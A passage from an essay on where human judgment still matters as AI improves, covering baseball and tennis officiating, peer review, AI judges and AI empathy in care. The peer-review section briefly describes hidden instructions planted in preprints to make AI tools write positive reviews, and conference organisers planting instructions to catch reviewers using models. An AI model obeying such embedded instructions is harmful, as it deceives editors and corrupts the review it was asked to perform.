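| Spring training fans, 2025 | 69% | 31% | not offered |

Full automation was the least popular option wherever MLB offered it. Yet in 2024, 62% of players and coaches wanted the machine to make the final call on at least some pitches, so they were not defending the umpire's errors. Among fans, 77% wanted a person to make at least the first call. Umpires' preferences are less clear. MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation to a challenge system.

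The league's guide for fans, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), gives several reasons for rejecting full automation. People still wanted a human with a feel for the game. Walks became more common, which slowed games down. Catchers would also have lost the art of framing, which is catching a borderline pitch with small movements that make it look like a strike.

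The complaint about walks is a weak argument for human umpires. Newsday reported that walks rose 7.3% in the first full month of the 2026 season, when umpires still made the first call. A smaller strike zone produces more walks whether a human or a machine enforces it, and the league can change the zone's dimensions.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. MLB gave those fans two choices, challenges or human umpires, so anyone who wanted full automation had to pick one of those. The league's guide later described the same 69% as support for "full ABS", which was not an option. Independent commercial polls are not much better, because respondents who rarely watch baseball can tell us little about what the game would lose. Scripps News reported a survey by Talker Research in which 38% of respondents loved the new system, 20% disagreed and 42% did not know what to think.

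### Tennis and its line judges

Tennis has gone further than baseball. The men's tour moved to electronic line calling at all its tournaments in 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges the same year. The French Open decided to keep its line judges for 2026. The tournament is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect.

The outcomes differ because a line judge has one duty, to decide whether a ball near a particular line landed in or out. The line is the same for every player, and tennis players aren't admired for misleading the line judge. Replacing line judges therefore automated little besides measurement, and the chair umpire stayed to do the rest. An umpire's judgment still matters when the machine fails. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off part of the system during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova. A shot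 from Kartal landed out, no call came, and the chair umpire ordered a replay of a point that Pavlyuchenkova should have won.

Before tennis automated these calls, it had a challenge system like baseball's, introduced in 2006. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used it to study how officials behave when a machine can overrule them. They combined records of where balls landed and which calls players challenged in 698 men's singles matches between 2005 and 2009. Hawk-Eye tracked the ball at some tournaments before players could appeal to it, so the researchers could compare officials' original calls with and without review.

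Officials became more willing to call close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed within the same distance inside the line, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

This may be because the two mistakes have different consequences once they are corrected. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, Hawk-Eye shows that it was out and the point is settled. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue about that decision. Officials seem to have avoided the mistake that would cause them more trouble. Within matches, their calls also shifted more after a wrong "out" call had been reversed than after a wrong "in" call had been.

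The researchers found no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their errors. Within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. However, tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" was smaller and statistically uncertain. Almog and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of baseball that found umpires adjusted their calls under the new challenge system.

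Any plan to keep a human in charge and have a machine check the work should allow for the human deciding differently once the checks begin. In the tennis data, players secured corrections for only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls near the line, so a change in the officials' habits affected many points that no machine reviewed.

### Human error as drama

In June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. Only about 20 pitchers had ever managed one. The umpire Jim Joyce called the last runner safe, but replays showed that he was out. After watching the replay, Joyce admitted his mistake and apologised in tears, and Galarraga forgave him. People who defend human umpires can point out that fans remember the apology at least as well as most perfect games, and that a machine's error would have led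 to a technical report instead.

But the call that created the drama also denied Galarraga official credit for a perfect game he had earned. If a contest exists to show what the players can do, a wrong call hides that, much as cheating does. Fans may enjoy the story afterwards, but it would be strange to tell a pitcher beforehand that he should risk losing his achievement for their enjoyment.

Framing gives the defenders a better case because it is a skill that catchers spend years learning, and it would be worthless against an umpire who could not be fooled. In baseball, unlike tennis, an accurate camera would therefore take away part of a player's task. Framing does not strictly require a human umpire, since a bad enough camera could also be fooled. But few people would admire a catcher for exploiting a software fault in the way they admire him for deceiving an experienced umpire.

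The challenge system preserves pitch framing and adds some drama. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) observes that it makes the decision to challenge a call part of the game. The Yankees pitcher Paul Blackburn told ABC30's *What MLB players think of automated ball-strike challenge rule* that challenges bring "a little bit of quick excitement". They also change who gets blamed for a bad call. Defector calls it a "skill issue" when a team has wasted its challenges and then suffers one.

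That excitement does depend on umpires making mistakes, since nobody would challenge a perfect one. The league could correct every wrong call, but it deliberately leaves some uncorrected. Hart's argument shows that an umpire's authority does not justify this choice. It has to be justified by what players and fans would lose if every call were corrected, and so far the best evidence of that loss is the preference of people who have played under both systems.

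### What a peer adds to finding mistakes

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers in the same field to review papers before an editor or committee decides whether to publish them. Reviewers check facts, such as whether a calculation is right, and apply standards, such as whether a result is important enough. The editor's decision is final in Hart's sense: rejecting a correct paper does not make it wrong.

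Human reviewers miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine deliberately added major errors to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three on average. If a program found six, authors and readers would be better off, and it is hard to see what they would lose by not having a human find them.

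Importance is different, because a result matters to a field partly through what people in the field can do with it. A reviewer who has worked on similar questions for years is one of those people, and if she cannot follow the argument, other readers will probably struggle too. A language model might predict her reaction accurately, but the prediction would not replace her judgment. In Hart's example of the scorer, a player who states the score is applying the scoring rule, not guessing what the scorer will announce. Likewise, a reviewer who calls a result important is applying the field's standards and helping to shape them. If every reviewer were a model trained on old reviews, researchers would no longer be deciding what their own field should value.

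That argument assumes that reviewers share a standard, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, two independent committees reviewed the same sample of submissions (Beygelzimer et al., 2023). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers, and the researchers estimated that rerunning the review would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. An author whose paper is rejected because of which committee reviewed it has not benefited much from human judgment.

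A single model could be more consistent, but it could also repeat the same mistake. A paper that one human reviewer undervalues may find a better reader at the next journal, but a model used by every journal would undervalue it everywhere. Authors could also learn to exploit the model. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI tools to give positive reviews. That is a kind of framing, but scientists do not regard it as an art, because a paper's acceptance is supposed to be evidence about the research.

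### Rules for reviewers and official trials

Funders have objected to AI mostly because of confidentiality. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, because nobody could guarantee where an uploaded application would end up. That December, the National Science Foundation banned uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved. Nature Portfolio journals ask reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools and to declare any help from AI in assessing a paper's claims. A secure model running on a funder's own computers would resolve the confidentiality problem, so confidentiality does not justify requiring human judgment for its own sake.

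The International Conference on Machine Learning instead set two rules for its 2026 reviewers. Some could not use language models at all. Others could use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to identify its strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. The second rule allows the technology but reserves judgment of the paper for a person. To enforce the complete ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted files that would make a model insert particular phrases into a review. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers connected to reviewers who had agreed to the ban and broken it.

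Conferences have also tried AI openly. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, organisers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews to receive AI feedback on vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore it. Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, found that 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, which grew by an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. Because the organisers assigned the feedback at random, this is good evidence that AI can help people write clearer reviews, but it does not show whether the conference chose better papers.

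The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further at its 2026 conference and gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI gave no score and did not recommend acceptance or rejection. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. They knew which reviews came from AI, and authors were rating criticism of their own work, so the survey is better evidence of how useful people found the reviews than of how accurate the reviews were. It still suggests that, for checking technical work, many researchers already value the content of a review more than the fact that a colleague wrote it.

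## Judges in court

Like a referee, a judge establishes facts and applies standards, but a judge can also take away someone's home, children or freedom. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts sentencing with diagnosing cancer. A patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a program made it. But to Tasioulas, a sentence from a robot judge seems to sacrifice something important, even if it is less biased than a human judge's.

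If he is right, people may have a right to a human decision. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes three duties that such a right could impose on a court: to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal from a machine to a person, or to avoid using a machine at all, whatever the parties want. These duties differ greatly in how much they limit the use of programs. If people can only appeal, a program can still decide thousands of cases, with a few going to a judge. A ban prevents even a defendant who would prefer the program from choosing it.

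### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for human judges is that when a court punishes people, it owes them a judge who answers for the decision. A judge answers for a decision only if, besides causing it, she has committed herself to applying the law and concluded that the law requires this result. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that AI cannot make such commitments. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if a human might make more mistakes, though Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

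Tasioulas accepts that the people who design a program and decide to use it are responsible for what it does, but thinks this differs from a judge's responsibility. The designers answer in a general way to everyone the program affects, while a judge is responsible for a particular decision about one person. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the difference matters. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated calculation to claim debts unlawfully from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. Ministers and officials had approved the scheme, but in most cases no official had looked at the person's circumstances and concluded that they owed the money.

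Human judges, however, are often less accountable than one would expect from this argument. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl believed that surgeons were removing her appendix. She later discovered the truth and sued, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge was immune. A law that made the operator of an AI judge pay for its mistakes would have offered her more redress.

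If accountability means compensating victims and deterring carelessness, good liability rules could provide it without a human judge. But the defendant may also want a particular person to have judged him and to stand by that judgment, and making a program more accurate does not help provide that.

### Reasons a defendant can understand

The law guides people with rules they can know in advance. A court should therefore be able to show the losing side how those rules led to the result, and critics doubt that a machine can do this. Tasioulas compares machine learning to a doctor in Plato's *Laws* who simply prescribes what has worked before, unlike another doctor who explains the illness and persuades the patient to accept treatment.

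A machine's explanation may be unavailable, or too technical for a defendant to follow. It may also be the wrong kind of explanation. Lex Machina, which predicts the results of US patent cases, uses information such as the names of the judges and law firms. A party may be likely to win because of who represents it, but that is not a legal reason why it should win. A program might also compose a proper legal justification that played no part in its decision.

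Language models now write legal reasons that a defendant can read, so the last of these worries is the most serious. The best reply is that human judges also justify decisions they reached on other grounds. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the predominant style of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and that this follows from how people make complex decisions. Nobody can directly check whether the precedent a judge cites persuaded her or she simply disliked the defendant.

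*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* makes the stronger claim that a machine's rationale will always be deficient because it relies on statistical correlations and causal inferences. But describing a program statistically does not rule out that legal reasons play a part in its decisions, just as describing a judge's neurons does not rule it out for hers. A more useful test is whether the ruling changes when legally relevant facts change and stays the same when irrelevant facts, such as the defendant's name, change. Researchers can run that test on a program thousands of times. Intelligible reasons are part of the outcome, so machines may eventually provide them better than people do.

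### Solidarity between rational beings

Tasioulas's argument from solidarity starts from the capacity of both judge and defendant to step back from their impulses, consider the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. The law presupposes that both have this capacity, since the defendant was supposed to follow the law and the judge is supposed to apply it. When the judge tries the defendant, each recognises this capacity in the other. A machine that lacks it cannot take part in this recognition, so something valuable is missing even if the sentence is correct.

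Tasioulas thinks the same is true of mercy. A judge who shortens a sentence because the offender had an abusive childhood may think that she could have ended up in the same position. A program could take the same number of months off, but he thinks the shorter sentence would not mean the same thing.

Critics can object that Tasioulas is comparing machines with ideal judges. A magistrate who rushes through a long list of guilty pleas in an afternoon shows the defendants little solidarity. Tasioulas answers that people can at least hope for solidarity from a human judge, and that this hope is valuable. The hope does little for a defendant whose magistrate is tired and inattentive, but it helps explain why people would say she had treated him badly, while nobody would reproach a program for lacking fellow feeling.

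Greater accuracy does not weaken the argument from solidarity, but a machine that could question its own goals and change them for moral reasons might. Tasioulas denies that even artificial general intelligence would have the necessary capacity, because AI researchers such as Stuart Russell define intelligence as choosing effective means to given ends. But that definition does not determine what future machines will be able to do, and he would need another ground for excluding one that could revise its goals in this way.

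### A judge who could be the defendant

A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could also be tried for theft. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, because judgment is then a form of self-rule. An AI judge does not risk prison, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

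The argument from role-reversibility is meant to hold even if machines produce better results in every respect. The strongest reply is that role-reversibility matters because it gives judges a reason to be fair and careful, since they could face the same treatment. If an AI judge were fair and careful for other reasons, it is unclear what harm its immunity from punishment would do. Defenders must then say that self-rule is valuable in itself, which is plausible for a jury but less so for a professional judge whom voters did not choose and cannot remove.

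Human courts don't always meet the standard either. An American immigration judge can order someone deported but, as a US citizen, cannot be deported. The judge might have been born in another country, but that only lets us imagine the roles reversed. If imagining it is enough, the argument becomes much like the argument from solidarity.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role-reversibility with mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle. An experiment on sympathy shows why mercy is hard to assess. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to about 30 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower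 court. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy influenced the judges. Because the sympathetic details had no legal bearing on the appeal, readers may disagree about whether the judges showed mercy or bias against unlikeable defendants.

### The case for machine judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh imagines competitions in which expert lawyers compare a program's opinions with those of human judges. If the program regularly wins and its operators can protect it from hacking, he argues, people should in principle accept it as a judge. He regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to sound decisions, so a machine that decides equally well doesn't need them. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it becomes hard to say why anyone should prefer judges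 who produce "a worse work product".

His test has a weakness even for people who care only about results. A talented lawyer can write a persuasive opinion for either side, and a sufficiently good program could too, so a panel might admire the opinion without noticing that the wrong party had won. Human opinions can mislead readers in the same way, and a court's ruling, like that of Hart's scorer, can be final and still mistaken. A better competition would also test whether the program reaches the same result when the parties' lawyers present the same facts differently.

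In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country whose AI judge also gives advisory opinions, which human courts rarely do, so that people can find out whether something is legal before they do it. Tasioulas holds that the rule of law matters mainly because it lets people take the law into account when deciding what to do. A reliable ruling in advance would serve that purpose better than an explanation afterwards, even one from a human judge.

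In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that such a right has a sound basis. He observes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely, and finds that none of the justifications he considers, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, supports a general right. He would have people insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, as The Regulatory Review explains in *A Right to a Better Decision*. His conclusion is convincing for the arguments about accuracy and explanation, but less so for solidarity, because a better decision does not replace recognition by another person.

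Human justice is also inconsistent, slow and expensive. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. He also cites an OECD finding that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. He put India's court backlog at 30 million cases, and it has since passed 50 million. A worker who waits six years for a human judge to hear a claim for unpaid wages may have been better off with a program that decided it in a week.

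Using a machine doesn't necessarily solve these problems. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an algorithm will treat identical cases identically if its source code stays the same. That is true of a fixed formula, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. A consistent program can also repeat the same bias in every case. Tasioulas adds that advocates of automation sometimes simplify the task to suit the machine. Treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's family.

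### What people think is fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how Americans react to algorithmic judges. Each participant read one story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The man always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second, larger experiment used only the bail story.

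| Change to the story | Study 1: 1,710 people, 2020 | Study 2: 5,086 people, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing made the procedure seem fairer even when John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. In the second study, the average benefits of a hearing and clear reasoning add up to 0.58 points, the same as the penalty for using an algorithm. By that estimate, an algorithm that offers both would seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither, but less fair than a human judge who offers both.

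The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally expert, but participants don't seem to have fully believed this. In an exploratory analysis, their doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their feeling that it could not understand John or give him a voice. So the label "algorithm" changed their beliefs about the outcome, which is the problem Dafoe and colleagues identified in survey experiments. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people value human judgment for its own sake, and it may shrink if machines prove more accurate. Participants were also reading about a stranger, and someone facing prison themselves might care much more about who sentences them.

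Recent experiments have added a human who reviews the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments with a total of 7,651 participants and found that adding the human closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and those working with AI.

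Chen and Hermstrüwer's team warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a flawed automated procedure look legitimate. A Nevada plan described in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) shows how this could happen. An AI tool would draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, and a human referee would review and sign them. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, let alone take responsibility for rejecting someone's claim. Referees who agree with a draft only have to sign it, while those who disagree must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

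### Current rules for courts and arbitrators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and it treats similar tools for alternative dispute resolution the same way. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are exempt. According to the Act's preamble, a human must make the final decision, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and no article of the Act bans AI judges outright. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) finds that overseeing these systems is too big a task to leave to the judges who use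 them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Someone who falls under the contract or consent exception can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR does not cover criminal prosecutions and sentences, but a separate directive has a similar rule for them.

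The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation can add a person who approves whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl concludes that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and proposes protecting human agency by other legal means.

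Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial before an independent and impartial tribunal, but does not specify that the tribunal's members must be human. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, argues that courts should interpret the article in light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation.

Judges' own guidance is more cautious than the legislation. In England and Wales, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises them against using AI chatbots for legal analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts in July 2025 warned against letting AI decide cases. That October, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff members had used AI to help draft orders containing serious errors. Both had withdrawn the orders and had to explain themselves to a senator. A named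 judge was clearly accountable for each order, although this did not prevent the errors.

Arbitration gives the parties more freedom, because they can agree on who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. France, however, requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons.

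Two building firms that disagree about an invoice could legitimately settle the dispute by tossing a coin, so it is hard to object if they let a program decide it. Consent is less convincing when a company writes it into its terms of sale. In the camera story that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used, the purchase terms required the buyer to go to arbitration. Few customers read such terms, and a retailer that chooses the AI arbitrator has an incentive to choose one that favours retailers.

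### A parking fine and a prison sentence

Suppose a council's program fines a woman £70 for overstaying at a parking meter, and a court's program sentences her brother to four years in prison for robbery. Both programs apply the law as accurately as the best human judges.

The woman needs little explanation beyond a photograph and a time. If the fine is wrong, the council can refund it and compensate her. Nobody thinks much worse of her for being fined, so she loses little by not having another person recognise her as a rational being. She may still want to appeal to a human if she overstayed because she was helping someone who had collapsed, but the appeal mainly protects her from a program that handles unusual cases badly. Small decisions can still do great harm in large numbers, as they did in Robodebt, so the council also needs officials who answer for the system as a whole.

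Sentencing her brother requires weighing the seriousness of the robbery against his history and the pressures he was under. Reasonable judges could reach different answers. The sentence also condemns him on the public's behalf, and no court can give him back the years he serves. Tasioulas thinks the case for a human decision is strongest when the decision balances several values and seriously affects someone's interests. The arguments from solidarity and personal responsibility have real weight here, even though the program makes no mistakes.

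It isn't clear that the public draws the line in the same place. In the first study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, using an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.35 points for the camera refund and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

The brother might also prefer the program, especially if it could hear his case tomorrow and he would otherwise wait a year in jail for a human judge. Defendants can already give up their trial by pleading guilty. If the right to a human judge exists for his benefit, he should probably be able to give that up too. Forbidding this requires a reason beyond his own interests, such as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that citizens who punish in a democracy should do the judging themselves. Allowing it also carries a practical risk, because a government that offered quick machine trials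 could let the queue for human judges grow until defendants in jail had no real choice.

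## Care, comfort and religious office

A care worker lifts a man out of bed, counts out his tablets and reminds him to drink. She may also sit with him because his wife has just died. The lifting, counting and reminding are tasks that a good machine could take over with little loss. Sitting with him is a relation, in which she attends to him, feels something with him and gives him time she could have spent elsewhere. *Why care resists coding* draws a similar distinction in medicine. It has little objection to AI that supports clinicians who remain responsible for what they tell patients, and objects mainly to AI that replaces part of their dealings with patients.

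### What comfort requires

Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy (understanding a feeling) from affective empathy (sharing it). Psychologists often add motivational empathy, which is concern for the person and readiness to help. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) expect AI to do well at understanding feelings but argue that current systems neither share them nor care about the person.

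They also argue that sympathy shows you matter to someone because it takes effort. It tires people, so they ration it and give most of it to those close to them. A chatbot loses nothing by replying and would reply just as warmly to anyone, so its sympathy doesn't show that you matter to it. On this view, comfort needs a being who feels and who could have chosen to put the effort elsewhere.

Suppose a bored nurse holds a patient's hand while thinking about her holiday. She is there because she is on the rota, and she could empathise with him but doesn't. By the argument's standard she gives him little comfort, so the argument favours attentive people rather than people in general. The patient can at least hope that she will start to listen, much as Tasioulas's defendant can hope for solidarity from a tired magistrate.

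Suppose engineers build a machine that feels for patients but cannot help being kind. It fails the requirement that a carer could have chosen otherwise. But many parents can't help caring about their children either, and the comfort they give is worth no less. Choice and sacrifice seem to matter mainly as evidence of caring, which we need because people can fake concern. If we knew that the machine cared, its unlimited time would matter much less, though a patient might still miss being singled out. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that present machines don't feel.

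A patient might also feel better while being deceived into believing that a volunteer writes to her every evening, when a program writes the messages. Something similar happened at Koko, an online peer-support service. Its co-founder Rob Morris said in January 2023 that volunteers had used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages above those people wrote alone, but Morris said the approach stopped working once recipients learned that a machine had helped.

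If a patient never learns that the sympathy she received came from an AI, her relief is real, but she feels it because she mistakenly thinks somebody cares. She would probably object if she knew. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, is optimistic about artificial sympathy but calls its undisclosed use "dishonest and manipulative".

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy shouldn't depend on what the recipient believes about its source, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts it is genuine. This is a good argument for valuing empathy from a machine that feels it, even if nobody trusts the machine, but it doesn't apply to a machine that people trust but that feels nothing.

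### Identical replies under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs. These participants rated the replies 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than the others did. That is a modest gap, since a randomly chosen person from this group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

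The gap depended on the kind of empathy in the reply. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that researchers prompted the AI to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that emphasised understanding, but people rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. A general suspicion that AI writing is poor should have lowered all three ratings. The pattern therefore partly answers Dafoe and colleagues' worry that a label changes other beliefs too, which makes it better evidence of process value than most label experiments provide.

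Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a different AI model and 272 participants and found a larger gap of 0.47 standard deviations. The gap was again clear for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. Rubin and Li's team had also found that people rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped with it. Zhao, using a smaller sample, did not confirm this.

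Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They varied the author label independently of the true author, so they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The table gives differences in standard deviations.

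| Experiment | What people rated | Advantage of a "human" label | Advantage of AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy | 0.34 | Not tested |
| Zhao | Empathy | 0.47 | Not tested |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Overall quality | Not significant | 0.41 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Overall quality | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The researchers excluded 31% of participants from Festor's first experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The rest gave AI-labelled advice lower average ratings on every measure, but the differences were too small to pass the researchers' strict test. In the second experiment, which repeated the label on every page, participants rated AI-labelled advice lower for overall quality and for sharing the friend's emotions.

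These participants were judging advice about an imaginary couple, whereas Rubin's had written about their own lives. The label may matter less to people who don't need comforting. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports other experiments with outside judges, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. The judges still rated AI replies above human ones when they knew who had written each.

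### Preferring the worse reply

When people can choose between comfort from a human and comfort from an AI, many choose the human even though they like human replies less than AI ones. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine misfortunes such as a father's sudden death. Before each reply, participants chose between two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI".

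Participants chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third, yet they rated the AI replies higher. On a seven-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.89 points higher in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points in the third, which used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by crisis responders.

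Participants chose a human 57% of the time, which is only a mild preference. The human replies were also written in advance, so nobody had spent time on the particular participant who read them. If people value human sympathy because someone has made an effort for them, these replies should have had little of that value. Participants may have chosen the human out of habit, or may not have thought about how the experimenters had obtained the replies.

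In Rubin and Li's studies, participants could get an AI reply immediately or wait for a human one. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, while Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* mentions days or weeks. A sympathetic reply two years later relieves very little distress, so anyone willing to wait that long wants something besides relief. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some people chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. All they could gain was the knowledge that a person had read it.

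### Two weeks of texting

A single reply can't show whether a chatbot's company helps over time. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment that the university led with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

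The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after writing the diary. But they were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that a chatbot gives people no chance to give something back. If she is right, the argument from cost is incomplete, because people also want to be needed.

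This test did not compare a human and an AI offering the same thing. A fellow student can become a friend, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. The same review cites work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users spend less time with people. This doesn't establish that companionship is the cause, since people may turn to an AI companion because their friendships are already failing.

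### When people want a machine

Some people would rather have no human present during intimate care. *A robotic shower system* reports focus groups in which some potential users wanted the machine for privacy and independence, while others wanted a person, partly for the conversation. *Does Humanness Matter?* reports the view that older men in particular might feel less embarrassed if a robot helped with intimate tasks instead of a female carer.

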